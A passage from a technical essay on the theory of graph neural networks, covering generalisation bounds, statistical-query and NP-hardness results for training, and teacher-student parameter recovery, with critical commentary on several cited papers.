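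| 1 | 595 | 14.4 | 3,624 | 8.9 | 25,417 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 595 | 30.8 | 4,239 | 14.4 | 26,872 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 595 | 39.3 | 4,317 | 16.6 | 27,048 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 595 | 37.1 | 4,317 | 16.4 | 27,059 | −0.1 |

(These gaps are differences between the reported average accuracies. For two layers on ENZYMES, Morris and colleagues print 39.9, which does not match their accuracies of 93.5 and 62.7.)

They interpret the results as largely confirming the theory. On MUTAGENICITY, the histograms and the gap do level off together, but I find the other two datasets hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

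The gap followed training accuracy more closely than it followed the number of histograms. On ENZYMES the number of histograms stayed at 595 from one layer onwards, while the gap rose from 14.4 to 39.3 points. Training accuracy there rose from 66.7% with one layer to 98.0% with three. On MCF-7 the number of histograms more than doubled, but there was almost no gap at any depth. Training accuracy stayed near 92%, and about 92% of the molecules belong to one class, so these networks did little better than always predicting that class. At width 1,024 the network did fit the MCF-7 training set, and a gap of 6 points appeared.

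The experiment on bit length is less direct, because Morris and colleagues could not easily vary the precision of the weights. They varied the width instead and measured how well networks fit random labels. On graphs with 70 nodes, networks of width 4 stayed below 75% training accuracy, while widths 64 and 256 fit the labels almost perfectly. This shows that wider networks can memorise more, but it does not isolate the effect of precision. Switching from 32 to 64 bits made no clear difference.

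### Counting colours in the sample

The VC dimension is a worst case over all possible graphs. Rademacher complexity looks only at the graphs in the sample and measures how well a set of functions can match random signs on them:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(G_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, bound this quantity for networks with outputs between −1 and 1. If colour refinement sorts the $m$ sample graphs into $p$ classes, then

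$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal F)\le\sqrt{p/m}.$$

The proof is short. Every network has a constant output $f_j$ on each class $I_j$, so the sum above equals $\sum_j f_jZ_j$, where $Z_j$ is the sum of the signs in class $j$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_j f_jZ_j\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_j|I_j|f_j^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j Z_j^2/|I_j|}.$$

The first root is at most $\sqrt m$, because the outputs are at most 1 in size. The average of $Z_j^2$ is $|I_j|$, so the second root is at most $\sqrt p$ on average. Dividing by $m$ gives the result.

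If the loss changes by at most $K$ times the change in the output, a standard theorem then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2K\sqrt{\frac pm}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A sample of 10,000 random graphs on five nodes has at most 34 classes, so with $K=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most 0.17. In real datasets, however, nearly every graph forms a separate class. ENZYMES has 595 classes among 600 graphs, so $\sqrt{p/m}$ is 0.996 and the bound exceeds any possible error rate.

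Carrasco and colleagues, who ran no experiments, conclude that more expressive power worsens generalisation because a finer colouring means a larger $p$. A larger $p$ raises the upper bound on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. On ENZYMES, even a perfect isomorphism test could raise $\sqrt{p/m}$ only from 0.996 to 1, so the bound cannot explain any noticeable difference between architectures there.

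### Bounds that ignore the labels

Both the VC dimension and the bound by Carrasco and colleagues depend on the architecture and the graphs but not on the labels, which is a serious limitation. In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of the training labels in three molecular benchmarks with random ones and trained the same four-layer network each time. Even when all the labels were random, the network reached 99% training accuracy, though it took somewhat longer, and test accuracy fell to chance. A bound that ignores the labels has the same value for real and random labels, so it must always be large enough to cover networks that do no better than chance on test data.

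Earlier bounds use the size of the trained weights, which can at least differ between networks trained on true labels and on random ones. According to Morris and colleagues, a 2020 bound by Garg and colleagues depends on the largest degree, the number of layers, the norms of the weight matrices and how steep the activation functions are. A year later, Liao and colleagues refined it using PAC-Bayes analysis, which considers random perturbations of the weights.

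Such bounds tend to be loose because they multiply the worst case of every layer. Even if no weight matrix lengthens any vector, adding a node's state to those of its four neighbours can make it five times as long, if all five vectors point the same way. Over five layers the possible growth is $5^5=3{,}125$, which real inputs rarely come near. Maskey and colleagues put the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds at around $10^{16}$ on benchmark data, although the error rate they bound cannot exceed 1.

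### Margins: when extra power helps

More expressive networks often do better on the same training set, which would be puzzling if more expressive power only raised the number of examples needed. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* addresses this by taking the labels into account. It represents each graph by a vector that counts the nodes of each colour in each round, and considers linear classifiers, which separate two classes of vectors by a flat boundary.

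Suppose the vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$, and the smallest convex regions around the two classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart. Then $\lambda$ is the margin, and the VC dimension of classifiers with this margin is proportional to $r^2/\lambda^2$. This does not depend on the number of coordinates, so the coordinates that a finer colouring adds do not by themselves increase the VC dimension. The VC dimension falls if the finer colouring moves the classes further apart relative to $r$.

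Distinguishing all the graphs does not guarantee a margin between the classes. For the earlier odd-or-even target, suppose each graph is represented by its number of nodes. Graphs of different sizes then get different values, but no threshold separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, and over a long range of sizes every threshold is right only about half the time. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* constructs distributions of graphs in which one round of colour refinement distinguishes every two graphs with different labels, yet no linear classifier on the colour counts beats chance outside the training set. Adding a node feature that indicates whether the node lies in a certain small pattern makes the classes linearly separable.

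In tests with graphs of 16 to 128 nodes, classifiers using the colour counts classified 46.5% to 47.3% of the test graphs correctly. Ordinary message-passing networks, which are not limited to linear rules, did only slightly better, at 47.9% to 49.0%. Both reached 100% when given the pattern feature.

Adding a pattern can also reduce the margin. To see both effects, scale every vector of colour counts to length 1.

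| | Counts before | Distance | Counts after adding a pattern | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern separates the classes | (6) and (6) | 0 | (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 1.41 |
| Pattern splits colours that already differ | (4, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 4) | 1 | (4, 2, 2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 2, 2) | 0.82 |

The top row shows the six-node cycle and the two triangles, with the triangle as the pattern. In the bottom row, the pattern splits the colours that distinguish the two graphs into smaller groups, so the colour they share has more weight. This brings the two points closer together, and because the margin is half the distance between them, $1/\lambda^2$ rises from 4 to 6.

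This cannot happen in one version of the method, which compares two graphs by taking the smaller of their two node counts for each colour and adding these up. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* proves that adding patterns never reduces the resulting distance, and states exactly when it increases. Suppose one graph has 5 nodes of some colour and the other has 4, so they share 4. If a pattern splits that colour into two, with 3 + 2 nodes in the first graph and 2 + 2 in the second, they still share 4 and the distance stays the same. If the split is 4 + 1 and 1 + 3, they share only 2 and the distance grows. The distance grows only if the graph with fewer nodes of the original colour has more nodes of one of the new colours. Even then, the margin may not grow, because the pattern may also increase the distance between graphs of the same class.

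The measured effects mostly agree with the theory. On random graphs, with four-node cycles as the pattern, smaller margins went with larger gaps:

| Edge probability | Margin | Gap between training and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 31.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 95.8 |

The last two rows are out of order, so the margin is not the whole explanation. On PROTEINS, a standard benchmark, every pattern tried reduced the margin and widened the gap.

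Among networks, the bounds cover only those that act as linear classifiers on their final graph vectors. There is some reason to expect training to find a large margin, but the proof is for networks without nonlinearities. If such a network can separate the training data and some further conditions hold, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges in direction to the weights with the largest margin.

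### Distance between training and test graphs

Maskey and colleagues assume that similar graphs tend to have similar labels, rather than requiring a margin. They measure similarity with the Tree Mover's Distance, which unrolls the surroundings of each node into a tree, with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on. It then pairs the trees of one graph with those of the other to minimise the total difference in features. For a more expressive architecture, they add the extra information, such as the number of triangles at each node, to the graph before computing the distance.

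Let $\xi$ be the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph. In simplified form, their bound for a trained network with $q$ weight matrices is

$$R_{\text{test}}\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma+O\!\left(\frac{\text{complexity}}{N^{2\alpha}\,\gamma^{1/q}\,\delta}+C\,\xi\right),\qquad 0<\alpha<\tfrac14.$$

$N$ is the number of training graphs, and $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of them on which the correct class's score does not exceed the highest other score by more than $\gamma$. The complexity term grows with the width, the size of the weights and the largest degree. The constant $C$ limits how fast the probability of each label can change with distance. Since $2\alpha$ is less than ½, halving the complexity term takes more than four times as many training graphs. Adding training graphs reduces $\xi$ only if they resemble the test graphs.

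The setting differs from PAC learning because the training and test graphs are fixed and only the labels are random. The proof also assumes that randomly drawn networks with large weights rarely do much worse on the test graphs than on the training graphs. This assumption is substantial because it is close to the kind of statement one wants to prove.

Extra features can only increase the distance. Suppose the two triangles are in the training set and the six-node cycle is a test graph. Their plain distance is 0. With triangle counts as features, each of the six nodes differs by 1, so the distance is at least 6. If the label depends on degrees alone, the extra feature worsens the bound without any benefit. If the label depends on triangles, the plain distance violates the assumption about labels, which requires graphs at distance 0 to have the same label probabilities. Maskey and colleagues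 conclude that a network should be only as expressive as the task requires. However, their theorem compares upper bounds, so it shows that excess power can weaken the guarantee but doesn't show that it increases the error.

They tested this on 3,000 random graphs. They labeled each graph by whether it had more cycles of length three and four than the median, counting those in a cycle basis, a small set of cycles that can be combined to form all the others. All the one-layer networks below had about 99% training accuracy.

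| Architecture, in order of expressive power | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9 |
| With counts of basis cycles up to length 3 | 86.6 |
| With counts up to length 4 | 97.9 |
| With counts up to length 7 | 96.6 |
| Subgraph network | 86.2 |
| Local 2-GNN (states for pairs of nodes) | 85.4 |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5 |

The winning network received the counts that define the labels, so its success is not surprising. The most expressive network did about as well as the plain one, given the variation between runs, so excess expressive power didn't help in this test, though it did little harm. The form of the extra information mattered more, since the plain network's test accuracy was again 84.9% when Maskey and colleagues gave it ordinary counts of all cycles up to length four instead of counts from the basis.

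On real molecules, accuracy fell as the test graphs became less similar to the training graphs, as the bound suggests. The bound was about $10^4$, far below the earlier $10^{16}$ but still far above 1. Maskey and colleagues describe their bounds as qualitative guidelines. Using them also requires knowing which distance matches the labels, and this is usually unknown for a new task.

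## How hard it is to find the weights by training

A learner can have enough examples to determine the target and still have no feasible way to find it. Parity functions show how large this gap can be. Each one labels a string of $n$ bits 1 if the bits at a fixed set $S$ of positions include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are $2^n$ such functions, one for each choice of $S$. For $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, the formula for finite sets of functions shows that about 7,400 examples are enough, but checking all $2^{100}$ functions against them is infeasible.

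Each example of a parity gives a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknown bits, one for each position, indicating whether it belongs to $S$. Gaussian elimination solves these equations in a fraction of a second. Gradient descent instead changes each weight according to an average over examples, and such averages contain almost no information about a parity.

### Learning from averages

The statistical query model describes learners that see only averages, never individual examples. Kearns introduced it in the 1990s to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, as Reyzin recounts in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). A statistical query consists of a function $q(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance $\tau$. The learner receives some number within $\tau$ of the average $\mathbb E[q(x,y)]$. A correlational query is the special case $q(x,y)=y\,h(x)$, which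 measures how strongly the label correlates with some function $h$ of the input.

With real data, one answers a query by averaging over a sample. Answering within a tolerance of $\tau = 0.01$ with 99% probability takes about 100,000 examples, and the number grows as $1/\tau^2$.

Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, show how gradient descent fits this model. For the squared loss, the derivative with respect to a weight $w$ is

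$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\big(F_w(x)-y\big)^2\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[F_w(x)\,\frac{\partial F_w(x)}{\partial w}\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[y\,\frac{\partial F_w(x)}{\partial w}\Big].$$

The first term does not involve the labels, so a learner who knows the input distribution can compute it. The second is a correlational query with $h=\partial F_w/\partial w$, after scaling to the permitted range. One step of gradient descent therefore makes one correlational query per weight. Other losses lead to general statistical queries.

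Correlational queries match gradient descent exactly only when the gradients are those of the expected loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that these queries can simulate gradient descent on that loss with random noise added to each step. In practice, each gradient is computed from a batch of $b$ examples, and *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) treats the gradient's sampling error, about $1/\sqrt b$, as the query tolerance.

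To see why parities defeat such a learner, write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so their correlation is 0. If $f_1,\dots,f_d$ are functions of this kind, every query function $h$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb E[f_i(x)h(x)]^2\ \le\ \mathbb E[h(x)^2]\ \le\ 1,$$

so at most $1/\tau^2$ of them have a correlation of size $\tau$ or more with $h$. For all the others, 0 is a permissible answer. An answer of 0 thus rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. With $n=100$ and $\tau=0.001$, that is a million out of $10^{30}$, so the learner may need about $10^{24}$ queries. Reyzin gives a similar proof by Szörényi that also covers functions with small correlations. The VC dimension of the parities is only $n$, so it gives no warning of this.

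### How much symmetry helps

Message-passing networks compute only permutation-invariant functions, which might make learning easier. Kiani and colleagues first consider all invariant functions with yes-or-no labels. They prove that any learner restricted to statistical queries with tolerance $\tau$ needs at least $\tau^2/(2\eta)$ queries to get the error below 1/4, where $\eta$ is the probability that two random inputs are the same up to renumbering the nodes.

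The proof idea resembles the one for parities. Each class of isomorphic graphs gets a random label. The labels of two graphs are then independent unless the graphs are isomorphic, so the true answer to a query has variance at most $\eta$ across the possible targets. By Chebyshev's inequality, the same answer is permissible for all but a fraction $\eta/\tau^2$ of the targets, so each query rules out at most that fraction.

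How much symmetry helps depends on the inputs. If the order of $n$ bits does not matter, only the number of ones does, and the bound falls to around $\sqrt n$. Symmetry helps far less for graphs. Ten nodes allow $2^{100}$ adjacency matrices, counting directed edges and edges from a node to itself. Each graph corresponds to at most $10!\approx3.6$ million of these matrices, one for each way of numbering its nodes, so there are still more than $10^{23}$ different graphs.

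Most of these functions are arbitrary lookup tables, which no small network can compute. So a useful lower bound for message-passing networks has to use targets that small networks can represent.

### Parities of degree counts

For each degree $i$, let $c_i(G)$ be the number of nodes in $G$ with that degree. Kiani and colleagues use the targets

$$g_{S,b}(G)=b+\sum_{i\in S}c_i(G)\ \bmod 2,$$

where $S$ is a set of degrees and $b$ is 0 or 1. In words, the label depends on whether the number of nodes whose degree lies in $S$ is even or odd.

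Take the path $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$ and add an edge between $b$ and $d$:

| | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the path | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nodes after adding $b$–$d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With $S=\{1\}$ and $b=0$, the new edge changes the count from 2 to 1 and flips the label from 0 to 1. The label stays 0 with $S=\{2\}$, and also with $S=\{1,3\}$, where the two changes cancel. A learner that doesn't know $S$ cannot tell which edges matter.

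A network with one message-passing layer and a small feed-forward network after the readout computes these functions exactly. If every feature is 1, sum aggregation gives each node its degree $d_v$, and

$$c_1(G)=\sum_{v}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(d_v)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d_v-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(d_v-2)\big].$$

For the path this is $6-2\cdot2+0=2$, and with the extra edge it is $8-2\cdot4+1=1$. The counts for other degrees work the same way. The feed-forward network then adds up the counts in $S$ and applies the zigzag of ReLUs used earlier to compute whether a number is odd. Each of the two layers needs $n+1$ units, so the network has about $n^2$ weights.

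Kiani and colleagues prove that learning the whole family to an error below 1/4 takes at least on the order of $\tau^2\exp(n^{c})$ statistical queries, for some constant $c>0$. In their random graphs, every possible directed edge is present with probability 1/2, and a node's degree is its number of outgoing edges. For a random choice of $S$ and $b$, the labels of two graphs are independent unless all their degree counts have the same parities. The previous argument therefore applies, with $\eta$ now the probability that two random graphs agree in all these parities. Each degree close to $n/2$ occurs at roughly $0.8\sqrt n$ nodes. Its count is almost equally likely to be even or odd, nearly independently of the other counts, so $\eta$ shrinks exponentially in a power of $n$.

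The theorem doesn't give the size of $n$ at which the bound becomes restrictive, but we can calculate it. Because the degrees of different nodes are independent in this distribution, $\eta$ is the average of $(1-2p_S)^{2n}$ over all sets $S$, where $p_S$ is the chance that a node's degree lies in $S$.

| Nodes | $\eta$, approximately | Lower bound on queries at $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.004 | less than 1 |
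| 100 | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | about 4,000 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-29}$ | more than $10^{24}$ |

At 100 nodes the network has more than 10,000 weights, so a single gradient step already makes more queries than the bound requires. At 1,000 nodes the bound rules out any feasible training from averages of this precision. (It is only a lower bound, so learning may be hard at 100 nodes too.)

### An experiment with 225 graphs

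Kiani and colleagues also trained networks on a target of this kind, using 225 random graphs with 15 nodes each and seven randomly chosen degrees in $S$. The main network was larger than the target requires: three graph-convolution layers with 32 channels, an average over the nodes, and a two-layer ReLU network of width 64. It could not fit even the training graphs. A smaller network also failed. Switching between three optimisers, with learning rates up to ten times above or below the default, made almost no difference.

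The learner had enough data. On 15-node graphs the family contains 65,536 different functions, so with 99% probability, every function in the family that fits 225 random examples is wrong on at most 7% of all graphs. Gaussian elimination finds such a function almost instantly once the parities of the degree counts are known.

The failure fits the theorem's general conclusion, but I don't think the theorem explains it. With 225 examples the sampling error is about 1/15, and at that tolerance the lower bound for 15 nodes is less than one query. The theorem also limits accuracy only on new graphs, so a network could still memorise the training set. A convolutional network in the same paper, trained on a different hard family, fitted its 500 training examples and failed on new ones. Something other than the query bound must have kept the graph network from fitting its training set, and the experiment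 does not identify it.

### One layer, many features

The second theorem keeps the graph fixed and lets the number $d$ of features per node grow. The features are independent Gaussian random numbers, and the network has one message-passing layer:

$$F(X)=\sum_{v\in V}\sum_{j=1}^{2k}a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot m_v),$$

where $m_v$ is the sum of the neighbours' feature vectors. Kiani and colleagues adapt a construction by Diakonikolas and colleagues for ordinary networks. Each target has a hidden two-dimensional plane in the $d$-dimensional feature space and depends only on the coordinates $(z_1,z_2)$ of $m_v$ in that plane. Its $2k$ units point in evenly spaced directions around the plane, with alternating signs.

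For $k=2$, the four units sum to $|z_1|-|z_2|$. This function has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with every linear function of the features, so trying linear functions gives a learner no information about where the plane lies. For general $k$, the target is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below $k$.

Guessing a nearly correct plane does not help much either. If the largest cosine between directions in two planes is $\rho$, the correlation between their targets is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.1$ and $k=10$, this bound is $10^{-10}$, and measuring a correlation that small takes about $10^{20}$ examples. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many planes with small overlaps, so the learner can't try them all.

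By the theorem, the learner must either make a number of correlational queries exponential in a power of $d$, or make at least one query with a tolerance as small as about $d^{-ck}$ plus an exponentially small term, for some constant $c>0$. This holds for any number of nodes, and for random graphs unless they almost always have no edges.

A single round of message passing is enough to make learning hard. The difficulty comes mainly from the ordinary network that every node applies to its aggregated features, and the graph adds little. The width matters more. If $k$ stays fixed while $d$ grows, the required tolerance shrinks only polynomially, so the theorem no longer rules out efficient learning. Kiani and colleagues mention polynomial-time algorithms for ordinary ReLU networks with a constant number of hidden units, but leave open whether these extend to invariant networks.

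Related bounds hold for networks that are made invariant by averaging an ordinary network over several reorderings of the input. If the reorderings form a group of polynomial size, such as the shifts in a convolutional network, learning again takes exponentially many queries unless some query is extremely precise. For certain networks that sort their input first, learning takes at least $n^{c\log n}$ queries, which grows faster than any polynomial.

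### Fitting a given architecture to data

The third result concerns the training set alone. Kiani and colleagues prove that, given a network architecture with one message-passing layer and a list of labelled graphs, it is NP-hard to decide whether some choice of weights classifies at least a certain share of the graphs correctly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm, gradient-based or not, can decide this for every training set in polynomial time.

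They translate a known hard problem into graphs. In that problem, the data are labelled strings of $n$ bits, and one looks for a weighted vote of the bits that gets a certain share of the labels right. The corresponding graph contains, for every bit $\ell$ that equals 1, a separate group of $\ell$ nodes that are all adjacent to one another and to themselves. The string 101 becomes a group of one node, a group of three, and two isolated nodes that make up the fixed total of six. Every node has feature −1. A node in a group of size $\ell$ therefore receives the sum $-\ell$, and the whole group adds some fixed amount $v_\ell$ to the output:

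$$F(G)=c+\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}v_\ell x_\ell .$$

With $n$ channels, the network can produce every combination of the amounts $v_\ell$, so finding good weights is the same problem as finding a good vote. The difficulty arises when no vote fits the labels perfectly, because linear programming quickly finds a perfect vote if one exists.

For ordinary networks, fitting can be hard even when a perfect fit exists. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and inputs of two numbers. Their proof assumes fewer hidden units than data points. A network with at least as many units as data points can fit any labels, as long as equal inputs have equal labels. The hardness result therefore applies to finding the best weights for a given architecture, and choosing a larger architecture may remove the hardness.

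A graph network inherits much of this difficulty. Ganian, Rocton and Wietheger (2025), in *Training One-Dimensional Graph Neural Networks is NP-Hard*, point out that on a graph without edges, a network that predicts node labels treats each node as a separate data point, just as an ordinary network would. They then ask whether the edges add any difficulty of their own. To isolate this, they give each node a single number as its state, so that a layer has just one weight and one bias:

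$$h_v\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(w\big(h_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u\big)+b\Big).$$

Without edges, finding an exact fit for such a network takes polynomial time. With edges, minimising the number of wrongly labelled nodes is NP-hard.

The proof encodes a puzzle in which each variable is true or false and exactly one variable in each given triple must be true. Two consecutive layers represent each variable, with biases of −1 and 0 for true and 0 and −1 for false. Chains of nodes carry the chosen values to the last layer, where one node per triple checks that its three values add up to 1. The hard cases need unusually deep networks, with two layers per variable and one more at the end, so a puzzle with 50 variables gives a network with 101 layers. Their labels are also deliberately contradictory, since every variable has two indistinguishable check nodes with the labels 1 and 2. The theorem does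 not cover exact fitting, which takes polynomial time without the ReLUs.

### How far the lower bounds reach

Some functions are hard to learn with correlational queries but easy with other queries. Suppose the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are uniform between −1 and 1, let $u_i=2|x_i|-1$, and let the label be $y=u_iu_ju_k$ for three unknown positions. The label is invariant to sign changes in the inputs. It has no correlation with any function of one or two inputs, which leaves 161,700 triples to search if $n=100$. But queries that use the squared label can test each position separately. The average of $y^2u_m^2$ is 1/45 if $m$ is one of the three positions and 1/81 if not, so a hundred queries are enough to find all three.

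Kiani and colleagues prove a general version for sparse polynomials in $r$ independent invariant quantities. Learning polynomials of degree $d$ takes at least on the order of $r^d$ correlational queries, while an algorithm that also uses squared labels needs only about $r^2\log r$ queries for a fixed number of terms. Their examples are inputs with sign changes or rotations, not graph networks. They also cite a proof by Vempala and Wilmes that general statistical queries can learn any finite family of real-valued functions if no two of them agree on more than a negligible set of inputs. The number of queries is proportional to the logarithm of the family's size. The algorithm is artificial, since its query amounts to looking up which function produced a given label, but its existence means the second theorem, about real-valued outputs, may not extend beyond correlational queries.

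The theorem about degree counts is stronger in this respect. Reyzin explains that correlational queries can answer every statistical query when the labels are yes-or-no and the input distribution is known. The bound therefore still holds if training uses a different loss.

Actual training also differs from the correlational query model. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) notes that the errors in correlational queries may be adversarial, whereas those in stochastic gradient descent come from random sampling. A lower bound might therefore depend on worse errors than training ever encounters. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) discusses using the same examples twice as a way for gradient descent to go beyond correlational queries. The first step changes the weights in proportion to the label, and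 at the second step this change passes through the network's nonlinearity, so the gradient can contain terms such as $y^2$. According to a theorem by Abbe and Sandon that Kiani and colleagues cite, stochastic gradient descent on a specially built network can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, though nobody trains such networks in practice.

Gaussian elimination fails if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because the equations then contradict one another. The best algorithm that Reyzin reports for parities with wrong labels takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, and most researchers believed in 2020 that no efficient one exists. Parities with noisy labels are therefore probably hard for all algorithms, not only for those that learn from averages.

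The input distribution matters at least as much as the type of query. The bound for degree counts needs graphs with many different degrees. Kiani and colleagues expect the bound to extend to sparser random graphs whose average degree still grows with $n$. But if no node has more than four neighbours, as in the carbon skeleton of a molecule, only five degrees are possible and the family has at most 64 functions. A learner can test them all with 64 correlational queries, however large the graphs are.

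The targets are also worst cases. Under a theorem of this kind, no learner of the given type succeeds on every function in the family, but few if any natural properties of graphs seem to depend on whether the number of nodes with certain degrees is odd. Kiani and colleagues conclude that the full class of functions represented by small invariant networks is unlikely to be a realistic model of natural data, at least in the worst case, because some of these functions are exponentially hard to learn. A guarantee requires further assumptions about the target or the training. For networks with one hidden layer, bounds on the size and conditioning of the target's weights are enough to make efficient algorithms possible.

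## Cases where training provably recovers the target network

Most theorems that guarantee successful training use a teacher–student setting. A hidden teacher network labels the data, and the learner trains a student network with the same architecture. The approximation error is zero because the teacher's weights are one possible choice for the student. Parameter recovery means finding these weights from the labels.

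The main results concern networks with one message-passing layer. Let $m_v$ be the sum or mean of the features of node $v$ and its neighbours. The teacher then computes

$$y_v=\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_j^*\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^*\cdot m_v)$$

for each node, or adds or averages these values over the graph. The learner knows the graph, the features, the labels and the number $K$ of hidden units. Each node has $d$ features, which are independent Gaussian random numbers.

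### What the labels can determine

Different weights can produce the same labels on every input, so no amount of data determines the weights completely. The network's output stays the same if we renumber the hidden units, or if we multiply $w_j$ by a positive number and divide $a_j$ by the same number. For example, $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)$.

For some teachers, the labels determine the function but not the individual directions of the weight vectors. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, two units with opposite weight vectors can cancel each other's nonlinearity. Two such pairs, with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, together compute $(w_1+w_2)\cdot m_v$, and so do any other two pairs whose directions have the same sum.

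Recovery also depends on the node features. If two features are equal at every node, only the sum of their weights affects the output, so training can't recover the individual weights. Gaussian features avoid this problem because they vary independently, but few real datasets have features like that. In a molecule, for example, a node's features usually encode its chemical element.

### Gradient descent without the derivative

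Li, Zou and Zhong (2021), in *Learning Graph Neural Networks with Approximate Gradient Descent*, study this model with means as the aggregation. For the squared loss, the exact gradient for $w_j$ is proportional to the average over nodes of

$$(\hat y_v-y_v)\,a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(w_j\cdot m_v)\,m_v,$$

where $\hat y_v$ is the student's prediction. The derivative $\mathrm{ReLU}'$ is 1 if the unit is active at the node and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues replace it with the inverse of a fixed matrix, which they compute before training from the average of $m_v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m_v)^\top$. With Gaussian features this matrix is just a number times the identity, so in effect every node counts equally, whether or not the unit is active there.

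The expected update is easy to work out by splitting $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ into $z/2+|z|/2$. The second part has the same value at $m_v$ and $-m_v$, so its correlation with $m_v$ is zero. Each unit therefore contributes only half its weight vector, and the correlation between the label and $m_v$ is proportional to $\sum_j a_j^*w_j^*$. Write $W$ for the matrix with columns $w_j$ and $a$ for the vector of output weights. Up to a constant factor in the step size $\alpha$, the expected update is

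$$W\leftarrow W-\alpha\,(Wa-W^*a^*)\,a^\top,$$

after which the algorithm rescales $W$ to norm 1. It updates $a$ by ordinary gradient descent.

With one hidden unit, this gives $w\leftarrow(1-\alpha a^2)\,w+\alpha a a^*w^*$. If $a$ and $a^*$ have the same sign and the step is small, every step turns $w$ towards $w^*$. Li and colleagues conclude that, with high probability,

$$\|W_t-W^*\|\ \le\ (1+\alpha\rho)^{-t/2}\,\|W_0-W^*\|+C\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}},$$

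where $n$ is the number of labelled nodes or graphs. The positive numbers $\rho$ and $C$ depend on the start, the graphs and the noise in the labels, but not on $n$. The first term shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is called linear convergence. The second is the statistical error, which only more data can reduce.

The initial weights must satisfy $\mathrm{Tr}(W^{*\top}W_0)\ge0$ and $a^*\cdot a_0\ge0$. A learner cannot check these conditions without knowing the teacher, but it can try all four sign combinations $(\pm W_0, \pm a_0)$, at least one of which satisfies both.

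### Why the theorem holds only for one hidden unit

The printed theorem allows any number of hidden units, but it cannot be true for two. Suppose the teacher has weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and both output weights are 1. Swapping these units does not change the labels. Suppose also that both of the student's units start at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ with output weight 1. This start meets the sign conditions for either order of the teacher's units, so the theorem would imply that, with enough data, $W$ converges to two different matrices. The student's two units actually receive identical updates and stay equal throughout training.

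The gap is in the proof of a lemma, at the claim that each expected step brings $W$ closer to $W^*$ by at least a certain amount. This claim follows for one unit but not for several, because the expected update of $W$ depends on the teacher only through $W^*a^*$, a vector of $d$ numbers, while $W^*$ contains $Kd$.

A less special example is the label $|z_1|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1)$, where $z_1$ is the first coordinate of $m_v$. The teacher's weight vectors are opposite, so $W^*a^*=0$. If the student starts with weight vectors $u$ and $-u$ and equal output weights, then $Wa$ is also zero, and so is the expected update of $W$. The student therefore keeps predicting a multiple of $|u\cdot m_v|$, whatever the direction of $u$. Ordinary gradient descent would turn $u$ towards the first coordinate, because the exact derivative uses information that the fixed matrix discards.

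The problem doesn't appear in the experiments, because Li and colleagues used two features and one hidden unit in all of them. The weights approached the teacher's for several activation functions, both on one graph with 1,000 nodes and on 1,000 graphs with five nodes each.

### Computing a good start from averages

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Learning of Graph Neural Networks with Guaranteed Generalizability*, prove recovery for several hidden units, but restrict the teacher more. Each of its $K$ output weights equals $1/K$, so only the order of the units is undetermined, and its weight vectors must be linearly independent. The data are one graph with $N$ nodes, some labelled, and the aggregation is an average weighted according to the node degrees.

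Their algorithm first computes a rough estimate of the weights and then improves it by gradient descent. The estimate comes from averages of the label times polynomials in the features. If the coordinates of $m$ have variance 1, the second-order average is

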